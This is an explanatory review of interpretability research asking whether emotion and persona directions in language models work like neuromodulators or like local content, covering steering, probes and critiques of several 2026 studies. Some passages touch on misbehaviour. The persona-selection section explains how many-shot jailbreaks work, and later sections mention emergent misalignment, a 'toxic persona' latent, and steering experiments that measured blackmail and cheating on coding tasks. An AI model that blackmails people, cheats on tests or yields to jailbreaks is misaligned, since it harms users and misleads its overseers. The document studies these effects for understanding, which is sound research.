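# Persona and emotion directions in language models as global states or local content

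## Activation directions, steering and neuromodulators

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. As it runs, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Certain directions in the space of these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts, including emotions such as desperation or calm, and character traits such as malice or sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Shifting the activations along one of these directions can change many of the model's behaviours at once, which has led some researchers to compare the directions with neuromodulators, brain chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how whole circuits respond.

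By that comparison, each direction would be a global state, a variable that affects many unrelated behaviours at once and carries no content specific to any one task. But the same direction might have a narrower role, such as marking that the current sentence is about an angry person. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about how a language model passes information along and what neuromodulators do in animals.

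### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?*, the vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron combines and enriches the information already in the vector. Both parts read the vector and add their results back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and starts again with the new token.

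Attention uses the KV cache. At every token, each attention head computes a key, which works as an index entry, and a value, which holds the information itself, and the cache stores both. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and adds the corresponding values to the current residual stream, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match the query. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, 8 heads in each of 80 layers draw on 100 earlier positions at the 101st token, which makes 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers.

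The residual stream starts afresh at each token, so nothing in it persists the way a chemical does in the fluid between neurons. Activity at one token can affect a later one only through the KV cache or the text already written.

### Finding a direction and reading it

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. A researcher runs the model on two sets of texts, averages its residual stream activity over each set at some layer, and takes the difference:

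v = (mean activity on set A) − (mean activity on set B)

Features that the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar, cancel out, leaving the differences between them, including any the researcher did not intend. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces the method to work published in 2022, which used positive and negative restaurant reviews and a small GPT-2 model.

Two directions with the same name need not point the same way, even within one model, if they were computed with different choices of set B. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took texts that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions and subtracted the average for neutral texts, so their anger direction contrasts anger with neutral text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5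 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and subtracted the average across all the emotions, so their anger direction contrasts anger with emotion in general.

Researchers build directions in much the same way for personas, which are recognisable characters with stable traits that a model enacts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. For each model, they took the average activation for its default, helpful manner and subtracted the average over only the roles it fully enacted. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, separates the model's default assistant character from other characters.

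Some groups also remove variation unrelated to emotion from their directions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that such confounds could change the readings, so they identified the main ways activity varies across emotionally neutral text and removed these components from each emotion vector. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used a similar method for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). They contrasted 224 passages about states such as serenity with 224 about states such as dread, then removed ten components estimated from neutral passages.

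Once a researcher has a direction, a projection gives a reading of it. The projection is how far the model's activity at a token lies along the direction. If v has length 1, it is the dot product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. Take a toy residual stream with three numbers instead of thousands, h = (2, 1, 0), and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose length is 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection is

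h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0

A direction used this way is called a probe. Lu and colleagues tracked how close a model stayed to its default character by averaging the projection on the Assistant Axis over each turn of a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their probes respond to meaning as well as to emotional vocabulary. They gave the model a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and varied only the number of milligrams, from safe to dangerous doses. The probe readings changed with the dose.

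These readings vary in quality. Sun and colleagues compared projections for 44,728 English words with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.71 for valence, but only 0.23 for arousal, the dimension that runs from calm to activated. The readings also have no natural zero. Sun and colleagues subtract an average activity before projecting, whereas *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, uses the plain dot product with activity averaged over a whole response. A projection of 2.0 therefore means little unless it is compared with another that the same researchers computed in the same way.

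### Steering

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. With α = 1.5, the toy residual stream becomes (2.9, 2.2, 0), and its projection on v rises from 2.0 to 2.9 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 3.5. When the direction has length 1, the projection changes by exactly α, and activity at right angles to v does not change.

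Steering along v does, however, change the projection on any direction that overlaps with v. Suppose w = (1, 0, 0) stands for another trait, which the steering was not meant to change. The projection on w rises from 2 to 2.9. The increase is α times the dot product of v and w, here 1.5 × 0.6. If steering towards one trait also changes a second, the two traits may share a mechanism, or their directions may just not be at right angles.

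In a steering example from Subramani, GPT-2 reproduced the sentence "the desserts were very bland" unchanged when the researchers added the positive-minus-negative direction at strengths 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.5, it wrote that the desserts were very tasty.

Readers cannot directly compare steering strengths from different papers because they do not share a unit. Some researchers use raw numbers. *Identity as Attractor* (2026) describes adding a vector of length 1 at strengths from 5 to 20, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) sets the vector to length 1 before multiplying it by α. The effect of a raw strength depends on the length of the residual stream before the addition. Adding a vector of length 10 changes a residual stream of length 200 only slightly but overwhelms one of length 5.

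Others therefore measure strength against the residual stream itself, though they choose different yardsticks:

- Sofroniew and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, use the average length at the layer where they steer, measured over a large body of text. A strength of 0.5 in the emotion study means half that length.
- *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) takes the average from an unsteered run of the model.
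- Berg and Kaiser add a calibration step. For each model they look for the strongest push that visibly shifts the valence of the text and still leaves it coherent, and they call that push a dose of 1.
- Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, rescale to the length of the activity they are about to change, because the same raw push made text unstable in some tasks and had negligible influence in others.

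The number of steered layers also matters. Lu and colleagues steer at one middle layer, while the study of valence and arousal adds its vector at every layer. These additions can accumulate because all layers write to the same residual stream.

Stronger steering does not reliably increase expression of a trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on many traits and found that expression peaked at moderate strength, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell steadily. Strong enough steering along any direction will disrupt a model and so change many behaviours. Berg and Kaiser therefore also steer along random directions with the same magnitude, and only the difference between the two effects is evidence about valence.

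### What neuromodulators do

Much of the signalling between neurons is point-to-point. One neuron releases a transmitter across a synapse, and the neuron on the other side becomes more or less likely to fire. Neuromodulators are substances that change how readily a neuron fires, how strong its synapses are and how those synapses adapt, though the review *Neurochemistry of Visual Attention* reports that the word has no exact definition. Eve Marder's review *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) concludes that the wiring diagram supplies only a minimal structure, and that the neuromodulators present at the time determine which working circuit the animal has.

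Neuromodulators often spread diffusely. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* contrasts wiring transmission, which follows defined routes, with volume transmission, in which signals spread through the fluid around cells. Volume transmission is less precise, but it reaches more cells and lasts longer, so relatively few serotonin neurons can influence feeding, social behaviour and mood. *Whole-organism behavioral profiling reveals a role for dopamine* notes that the neurons that make neuromodulators also tend to send their fibres to many brain regions.

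Neuromodulators often change the receiving neuron's gain, which is how strongly it responds to a given input. *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) gives the example of hungry fruit flies. Hunger makes certain dopamine neurons more active, and they release dopamine onto the endings of sugar-sensing neurons, so the same amount of sugar produces a larger response. The dopamine amplifies the response to sugar without itself signalling that sugar is present.

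Steering adds a constant, but in a network with thresholds, addition can also change gain. Consider a unit whose output stays at zero until its input passes 3 and then rises one for one. Inputs of 2.0 and 2.5 both produce zero. If steering adds 1.5 to each input, the outputs become 0.5 and 1.0, so the unit now responds to a difference that previously had no effect. The additive form of steering therefore does not rule out the comparison with neuromodulators.

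The effects of neuromodulation can also outlast their trigger. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* reports that for about ten minutes after repeated puffs of air, fruit flies are more active and are hypersensitive to startling stimuli. Anderson and Adolphs report that dopamine controls how long this state lasts. *Serotonin release from the neuronal cell body and its long-lasting effects* reports that modulation can last from minutes to months.

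Neuromodulators affect neurons differently depending on the receptors those neurons carry. *The Neuromodulatory Role of the Noradrenergic and Cholinergic Systems* warns that the actions of noradrenaline and acetylcholine vary so much by region and receptor that it is hard to draw broad conclusions about either.

In *Dissecting the Functional Organization of the C. elegans Serotonergic System*, Dag, Nwabudike and colleagues (2023) traced the neuromodulator serotonin from release to behaviour in a worm with 302 neurons. A type of neuron called NSM reaches into the worm's throat and is active only while the worm eats bacteria. It releases serotonin outside synapses, next to a bundle containing fibres from 196 neurons. The researchers engineered worms so that light would activate NSM, then shone the light when no food was present. The worms slowed down, moved their heads less and made more of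 the pumping movements they use to feed. These effects disappeared in worms that could not make serotonin and in worms that lacked all six known serotonin receptors.

The team then bred 64 strains, one for every combination of the six receptors. Three receptors drove the slowing. The other three did little by themselves but strengthened or weakened the response. Adding up the receptors' separate effects only partly predicted the slowing, so the researchers had to add 18 terms for interactions between receptors. Three hours without food prolonged the slowing. It also strengthened the response in worms whose only remaining receptor was one of two types, but not in worms left with only a third type.

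Switching NSM on did not change egg-laying or defecation. A neuromodulator leaves some behaviours unchanged, and its effects depend on the cell and on the animal's other states. So a direction in a language model can still be comparable to a neuromodulator even if it leaves some tasks unaffected or has different effects in different contexts.

### Four questions for a direction

Anderson and Adolphs wanted criteria for recognising emotion states in animals very unlike humans, without settling whether those animals feel anything. Their criteria include persistence, fan-in (many different stimuli can produce the state) and fan-out (the state has many different effects). For instance, shaken honeybees later respond more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell, even though the smell has nothing to do with shaking. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, contrasts such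 states with command neurons, the cells that trigger escape movements in crayfish and squid. A command neuron has a powerful effect, but that does not make it a global state, because it is generally either on or off, acts briefly, and links a narrow trigger to one rigid behaviour.

Applied to a direction in a language model, the biology suggests four questions.

1. Does one direction change many behaviours? Without this fan-out, the direction is closer to a command neuron.
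2. Does it act through shared computation? Serotonin alters how the worm's circuits process their inputs. A direction might do the equivalent, or it might only make certain words likelier, with each behaviour changing because it happens to depend on those words.
3. Does it last? In an animal the state can outlive its trigger. In a transformer any lasting effect has to travel through the text or the KV cache.
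4. Does the model set it itself? NSM becomes active when the worm eats, with no experimenter involved.

Steering experiments bear on the first three questions but cannot settle the fourth. In the most common design, the researcher adds the same vector, αv, at every token. All later layers receive it, and it affects the cached keys and values. The added signal is therefore a broadcast by construction, whatever v represents. If behaviour then changes across many tasks, the experiment shows that the rest of the network responds to a constant push along v, but not that the unsteered model ever produces such a push.

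Activating the NSM neuron with light showed that serotonin release can slow a worm. To learn whether worms use this signal naturally, Dag and colleagues recorded NSM in unstimulated animals as they crawled into food. Its activity rose at first contact and again where the food was denser. The equivalent of this recording in a language model is to measure the projection of its activations onto a direction during an unsteered run.

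Narrower steering designs help to some extent. Sofroniew and colleagues steered only on the words that named certain activities, then looked at which activities the model preferred. Berg and Kaiser steered while a model processed passages about one imaginary place, and switched the steering off before the model chose between that place and another. Any effect on the choice must therefore have lasted after the steering stopped, though the experimenter still decided how strong the steering was and where to apply it.

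Readings from unsteered runs are also ambiguous. If the projection on a distress direction stays high through a long conversation, the model may be maintaining a state, or the conversation may be upsetting throughout and produce the same reading separately at each token.

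## Three accounts of what the directions do

A distress reading could stay high for three reasons. The model may be maintaining a state, the text may still be upsetting, or attention may look up earlier activity whenever it is relevant and rebuild the state, with nothing kept active between tokens. Each possibility corresponds to a general account of what the directions do: global state, local content or retrieval. Some researchers hold two of these views at once. A broader theory about how training produces characters underlies all three.

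### Why characters organise behaviour

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why a language model would represent traits at all. In pre-training, a model learns to predict human writing. In one example, a story, David's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what David wants. Marks et al. think models learn to simulate a great many personas this way. Post-training, in which developers reward good answers, then mainly refines one persona, the Assistant.

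Their formal statement treats personas as competing hypotheses about who the Assistant is. Each training example, a prompt x with a reply y, raises the probability of the characters who would have replied that way. In symbols:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

One example is a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying that the United States had 38 states. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is a nineteenth-century character, who would use the archaic name 90% of the time, while a modern character would use it 1% of the time. One archaic answer raises the probability to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%. A second raises it to about 99%. The model wasn't trained on the number of states, but a nineteenth-century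 character who used archaic bird names would also say there were 38.

In the persona selection model, post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistant personas, and the conversation keeps updating it. The account explains many-shot jailbreaks as a result of this updating. These prompts are full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests, and the examples are strong evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

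The theory gives a non-biological reason for fan-out, which is that behaviours should change together in a model if they occur together in people. It also predicts that the model uses the same machinery for the Assistant as for other characters. To support this, Marks and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose a model's activity into many interpretable directions, or latents. Latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active on text in which humans show those traits, and adding them to the model's activity makes the Assistant show the traits too.

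The theory does not cover how a running model keeps track of the persona. A constant signal, a fresh inference at every token, or a lookup of earlier activity could each produce the same distribution. Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains.

### Persona directions as gateways

Beckmann and Butlin make the fullest case that the directions are global states. They hypothesise that persona directions are "gateway features", meaning that a single direction opens or closes a wide range of "inferential paths", the chains of features that lead a model from a prompt to an answer. In their account, the weights already contain all these paths, including ones that contradict each other, and the model's position along the direction determines which are active.

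Their main argument starts from emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Training on insecure code cannot plausibly teach a model malicious views about subjects such as medicine and politics, so the paths to such views must have existed already and the training must have opened them. Wang and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared a model's activity before and after such fine-tuning and found that a "toxic persona" latent controlled the effect most strongly.

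Beckmann and Butlin also base an argument on where in the network steering works. In the studies they cite, steering along persona directions has its largest effect in a narrow band of central layers and essentially none in late layers. This is what we would expect if the directions acted as a switch that selects paths, because steering in late layers would come after the selection. If a direction only made certain words more likely, steering should work in late layers too, since whatever is added to the residual stream there feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a direction found in the middle of the network may mean something else near the end. The residual stream also tends to grow as each layer adds to it, so a steering vector of fixed size has less effect in later layers.

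Beckmann and Butlin cite Gilg and colleagues as evidence that a persona changes a model's judgements, and not only how the model expresses them. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that encodes how much a model likes a task. With the default assistant persona, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. With an evil persona, it is strongly active for phishing. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar for a direction that encodes whether a claim is true. These results are probably the best evidence for the gateway hypothesis, because a change in what the model represents as true or attractive comes before any choice of words. But a defender of local content can reply that these directions could be ordinary content about the current speaker, since a model needs to represent what a speaker likes and believes to predict their next words.

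The hypothesis covers only some of the characters a model can play. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish deep personas from the shallow roles those personas play. In one study they cite, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model with a deeply induced Voldemort character did not.

### The comparison with neuromodulators

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare some directions in language models to serotonin. They write that serotonin regulates things like confidence, sensitivity to risk and flexibility, but does not carry information about a task. They argue that these directions similarly change how a model reasons without encoding what it is reasoning about, and they describe steering as a form of "artificial neuromodulation".

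Their experiment covers six states about the model's own situation. For each state they wrote 200 pairs of prompts, with the same question preceded by one framing in the first prompt and the opposite framing in the second. The questions were school mathematics problems for four of the states and multiple-choice knowledge questions for the other two. The researchers then trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish the two framings using the activity at the last token of the prompt. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 14, 30 and 235 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion.

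To steer the model, they scaled the probe's direction to length 1 and added it at a strength of −1, 0 or +1 while the model solved new mathematics problems. They scored each state by measuring features of the answer, such as its length or the number of hedging words or section headings. The steering effect is the score at +1 minus the score at −1, so a positive effect means the answers changed as predicted.

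| State | Opposite framings | Probe accuracy at 30B, first layer / best layer | Steering effect at 14B / 30B / 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | the answer will be scored / a friend is asking casually | 99% / 100% | −0.50 / −0.18 / 0.00 |
| Self-assessed capability | mathematical expert / small model that often errs | 90% / 100% | +0.29 / −0.14 / −0.44 |
| Perceived risk | safety-critical / no stakes | 95% / 100% | +0.01 / −0.12 / +0.49 |
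| Computational effort | answer at once / show all reasoning | 100% / 100% | −0.14 / +0.44 / +1.13 |
| Audience expertise | PhD researcher / five-year-old | 64% / 99% | −0.05 / −0.04 / −0.50 |
| Intentionality | precise answer only / explore creatively | 81% / 100% | +0.02 / +0.13 / −0.31 |

The probes were generally more accurate in larger models. Averaged over the six states, accuracy at the best layer was 63% in the smallest model, 85% at 14B and about 100% in the two largest Qwen models. It was 74% in Llama 4 Scout. The six directions were nearly at right angles to each other. The largest cosine between any two was 0.25, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. When Li and colleagues applied the probes without retraining to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy averaged about 80% across the Qwen models. They conclude that the states are real, separate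 and general across tasks.

The headline steering result at 14B is a rise in accuracy from 25% to 44%, which compares steering towards low self-assessed capability with steering towards high. The test had 16 questions. The model answered 4 correctly when steered towards low capability, 6 (38%) without steering, and 7 when steered towards high capability, a gain of one question over no steering. Even if the difference between the two extremes came from three questions changing from wrong to right and none changing back, three changes would all go the same way by chance one time in four. At 30B, the same steering lowered the score by one question and increased hedging, and the researchers acknowledge that the result did not fully replicate.

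Computational effort gave a stronger result. At 30B, steering towards immediate answers cut the average length from 686 words to 491, and correct answers rose from 13 to 14 out of 16. This looks like a real change in style with no obvious loss of accuracy. But even this state moved the wrong way at 14B, and no state moved as predicted in all three of the larger Qwen models.

Li and colleagues also steered along all six directions at once. Five of the six scores rose in the 30B model and four rose in the 235B model, which they take as support for their account. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would rise about 11% of the time and four or more about 34%.

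A more basic problem is that the probes may have detected the wording of the prompts rather than the states. In the 30B model, the effort probe was already perfect after the first layer, and three others scored at least 90% there. A single layer is unlikely to compute anything as abstract as how much effort to make, but it can easily pass along the presence of words like "answer immediately". Each state had fixed framings, so the wording and the supposed state always changed together. The SimpleQA test does not separate them, because it reused the same framings with new questions. A better design would follow Sofroniew and colleagues' Tylenol test, which changed only the dose, and use framings that evoke a state without sharing vocabulary.

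Some of the scores also rest on very little data. All the reported probe accuracies for the 235B model and Llama 4 Scout are multiples of one-seventh, which is what a test set of seven examples would produce. Their SimpleQA scores are all multiples of one-quarter. The right angles are weak evidence too, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The smallest model's intentionality probe performed at chance, yet its direction was nearly at right angles to the rest. When the researchers instead took differences between average activations, one shared component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variation. They interpret it as a signal that somebody had modified the prompt.

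Steering for evaluation awareness had the opposite of the predicted effect. At 30B, telling the model that its answer would be scored made the answer more formal, but steering along the corresponding direction made it less formal, and contractions such as "let's" doubled between the two steering extremes. Li and colleagues attribute this to a polarity mismatch between the probe and the score. But the labels on the training prompts determine which way the probe points, and the prompt itself had changed the score in the expected direction. If a reversed effect can be explained as a polarity mismatch, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the theory.

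The most useful finding may be that steering along the audience-expertise direction did almost nothing at 30B, even though the probe was 99% accurate. Li and colleagues infer that the model encodes the state without using it. But the effect at 235B was not negligible (−0.50), and the models clearly do use information about their audience. When asked about a Martian meteorite, the 235B model used 5,927 tokens for a researcher and 784 for a child. More likely, the probe found a direction that separates the two prompts but is not the one through which the audience affects the answer.

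The experiment gives little support to the comparison with neuromodulators, though it doesn't refute it. Li and colleagues write about modifying gain, but they measured only whether the output shifted, and a constant bias towards certain words could also cause that shift.

### Directions as local content

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their emotion directions very differently. They argue that the "desperate" direction encodes the concept of desperation, and is active at a token to the extent that the concept helps the model process the current context and predict the text that follows. They also reason from training. Desperate characters make different choices from calm ones, so a model that predicts stories and forum posts needs the concept when a desperate person is about to act, and has little use for it otherwise. Their readings fit this account, since they rise and fall with the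 content of the passage.

The same direction can also be active for the Assistant, the user or a character in a story. Neuromodulation is different, because the serotonin in a feeding worm reflects that worm's own meal and does not represent the meals of other worms.

Local content can still have wide effects. A model does its work by enacting a character, and in human writing desperation affects nearly everything a character does. If steering makes desperation relevant at every token, many behaviours should change, even without a separate, content-free variable.

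Sun and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, which they call lexical mediation. Refusals tend to use words like "can't", and compliant answers words like "Here". These words differ in valence and arousal, so steering along those dimensions changes which kind of word the model is likely to write, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. Two behaviours could then respond to the same direction only because both depend on emotionally loaded words. Sun and colleagues do not claim this is the only mechanism.

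The two arguments for local content are independent. Sofroniew and colleagues make a claim about when a direction is active, and Sun and colleagues make one about how pushing the model's activations along it changes behaviour. A direction that is active only at relevant tokens might still reorganise the model's computation there, and one that is always active might only make certain words more likely.

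The phrase "relevant to the coming text" can be stretched to fit almost any reading. The account makes a risky prediction only where a lasting state and the current text differ, as when a grieving character recites a multiplication table. Sofroniew and colleagues built dialogues roughly like this to look for a constant emotional signal and did not find one they trusted, though they caution that their methods could have missed it.

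### A state rebuilt by attention

The same researchers suggest that an emotion could last in a transformer without staying continuously active. Brains maintain states through recurrent activity and neuromodulators, but a transformer has less need to do so because it can look up its past at any token. An Assistant that seems gloomy throughout a conversation may be activating the concept of gloom afresh at each step, using attention to retrieve it from earlier in the text. If so, they argue, it may be wrong to require that an emotional state in a transformer persist.

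A model could store information about a character's fear in the KV cache and retrieve it later. For example, a frightened character speaks at token 50, and the residual stream has a large component along a fear direction. The attention heads compute keys and values from that stream, so the KV cache stores some information about the fear. Tokens 51 to 90 describe a train timetable, and the projection onto the fear direction drops. When the character speaks again at token 91, a query matches the key from token 50, and the stored value adds the fear component back to the residual stream. A probe would read high, then low, then high again, although the information stayed in the cache throughout.

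The cache can hold information that the written text does not yet show. In an example that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the line, and attention carried the plan forward until the word appeared. They propose that personas persist in a similar way. On their account, the Assistant's persona lapses while the model reads the user's words, and attention to the Assistant's earlier tokens then restores it. Their evidence includes a small experiment in which they edited the cache, and they call it preliminary.

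In normal use, it is hard to tell whether a model retrieves the persona from its cache or works it out again from the transcript, because the weights and tokens determine everything in an unsteered model's cache, apart from small rounding differences. When a conversation moves to another server, the provider usually recomputes the cache from the transcript and gets nearly the same activity. To tell which is happening, a researcher has to change the stored activity without changing the words.

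*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a clear example of such an edit, though in a task unrelated to emotion. The researchers fine-tuned several 7-billion-parameter models to write out each state of a system that changes by known rules. They then altered the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The models applied the next operation to the altered state rather than the written one. Internal activity can therefore override the transcript, at least in models trained for this task. The researchers caution that some edits may change behaviour simply by biasing the model towards a particular output.

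That caution applies to an experiment in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), in which researchers pushed only the first activation of a reply to a harmless request into the region typical of refusals. The model refused, and its activations at later tokens stayed in that region. A brief push can therefore have a lasting effect without a constant broadcast. But the later activations could have stayed there because attention retrieved the altered activation, or because the model had begun writing a refusal and continued it.

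Retrieval is compatible with either of the other accounts. The global-state and local-content accounts differ on what a direction does at the tokens where it is active, while retrieval concerns how it becomes active again later. Beckmann and Butlin combine retrieval with gateways, and Sofroniew and colleagues combine it with local content.

### What each account predicts

The table shows each account without such combinations. Beckmann and Butlin state what the gateway hypothesis implies for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning entries for local content and retrieval are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

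| | Global state | Local content | State rebuilt by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One direction changes many behaviours, including tasks to which the trait or emotion is irrelevant | Effects are wide only where the concept matters to the text, or where behaviour depends on words that the direction favours | Effects are widest where later tokens look up the stored activity, such as when the same character speaks again |
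| Route to behaviour | The direction changes how later layers process their input, so much of the effect remains when the favoured words can no longer become likelier | The direction makes some continuations likelier; on the word-choice version, most of the effect disappears when those words can no longer become likelier | The effect passes through stored keys and values, so editing them changes behaviour even though the text stays the same |
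| Persistence | The projection stays shifted through neutral passages and other speakers' turns | The projection follows the current passage and lasts only as long as the text calls for it | The projection falls in between and returns when the state is relevant; altering the cache prevents or changes its return |
| Fine-tuning | Narrow training adds a roughly constant shift along the direction, which appears on unrelated prompts | Training changes which contexts activate the concept, so the shift is largest in text like the training examples | Training changes what the model stores early in a reply, or how readily later tokens retrieve it |

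All three accounts allow a single direction to change many behaviours, so a wide range of effects alone will rarely decide between them. Tasks to which the concept should be irrelevant are more informative. If steering a model towards desperation changed how it sorts a list of numbers, and steering it equally strongly in random directions did not, the effect would be hard to explain as local content.

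If the projection onto a direction stayed flat through neutral text, that would count against the local-content account. It would not prove that the direction is a global state, because attention could be restoring the same activity at every token. Only interventions on the key-value cache could distinguish a global state from this repeated restoration.

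## How many behaviours an emotion direction changes

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the widest tests of one set of emotion directions. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along these directions and measured which activities it preferred, whether it blackmailed someone or cheated on coding tasks, and how readily it flattered users. Other groups have since repeated parts of this work in open models or steered other behaviours, and their results are less clear.

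### Building 171 emotion directions

Claude wrote 1,200 stories for each emotion, covering 100 topics such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through details such as a bounced rent cheque and a trip to the pawn shop. The researchers averaged the model's activity from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

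To remove confounds, they took out the components that together explained half of the variation in activity on emotionally neutral dialogues. This made the readings less noisy, but the qualitative findings were the same without this step.

Several checks suggest that the directions carry the meaning of the emotion words. In documents unrelated to the stories, each direction was most active in passages that illustrated its emotion. Adding the desperate direction made words like "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. The directions also responded to unstated emotion. For example, the sadness reading was high for a user whose dog had died that morning. When the researchers steered the model and asked what had just happened, it did not recount events from the stories, which it might have done if the directions had captured plots.

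The readings are less reliable for single tokens. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The passages with the highest readings suited the emotion, but at least 52% of the directions peaked on tokens that do not stand for any concept. When a document contained the emotion word itself, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. If Claude's directions behave similarly, an average over a passage is more reliable than a peak on one word.

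### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions using two dimensions, valence and arousal. If a model's emotion directions reduced to these two dimensions, they would look more like a pair of global controls than 171 separate concepts.

Researchers look for this structure with principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. In Claude, the first axis accounted for 26% of the variation among the 171 emotion directions and the second for 15%. Sofroniew and colleagues compared these axes with ratings from a human study, using the 45 emotions that appeared in both lists. The first axis correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. Most of the variation, about 59%, lies along other axes.

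Hollowell tested whether this geometry appears in a model from another company. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, did the same with two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They extracted each model's directions twice, once from stories Apertus wrote and once from stories Gemma wrote. Sun and colleagues compared the axes for their 27 emotions with the model's own ratings of the emotion words. The table gives their best match for a single axis.

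| Model | Match with valence | Match with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.17 or 0.45, depending on the stories |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.21 or 0.41, depending on the stories |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Valence is clearly the main axis in all five models, but the arousal result is less robust. In both of the models that van der Ben and colleagues studied, arousal was much clearer with the stories that Gemma had written, so part of what looks like a property of the model comes from the texts. The result also depends on the number of emotions. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median match with arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43, so he does not count arousal as replicated, despite the close agreement with Claude on the full set.

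The small number of emotions may also explain why Sun and colleagues could not find arousal on any single axis. They then fitted a weighted combination of several axes, which raised the match to 0.87 for arousal and 0.97 for valence. On the resulting plane, the 27 emotions form a rough circle, much as in a well-known psychological model. But a combination of several axes can fit 27 ratings fairly well without capturing arousal in general, and the fitted arousal axis matched human ratings of individual words only weakly.

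Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B instead formed a V, with neutral text at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the arms. They estimated that the variation in Gemma was spread over about 17 dimensions, close to the maximum of 19 for 20 emotions. That figure probably overstates the spread, because they measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier could tell them apart. In Gemma the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on average, so most pairs looked about equally distant.

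The geometry is weak evidence for a global state. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any layer has run. These vectors don't depend on context, so they cannot represent a state. Sofroniew and colleagues found the geometry unsurprising and expected a simple model of word meanings to show something similar. Any good representation of emotion words should organise them by valence and arousal, whether or not it affects behaviour.

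### Preferences

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured Claude's preferences. They wrote a list of 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping to plan a terrorist attack, and asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders, for 4,032 questions in total. They converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. The scores ranged from 521, for giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack, to 2,885, for openly admitting uncertainty.

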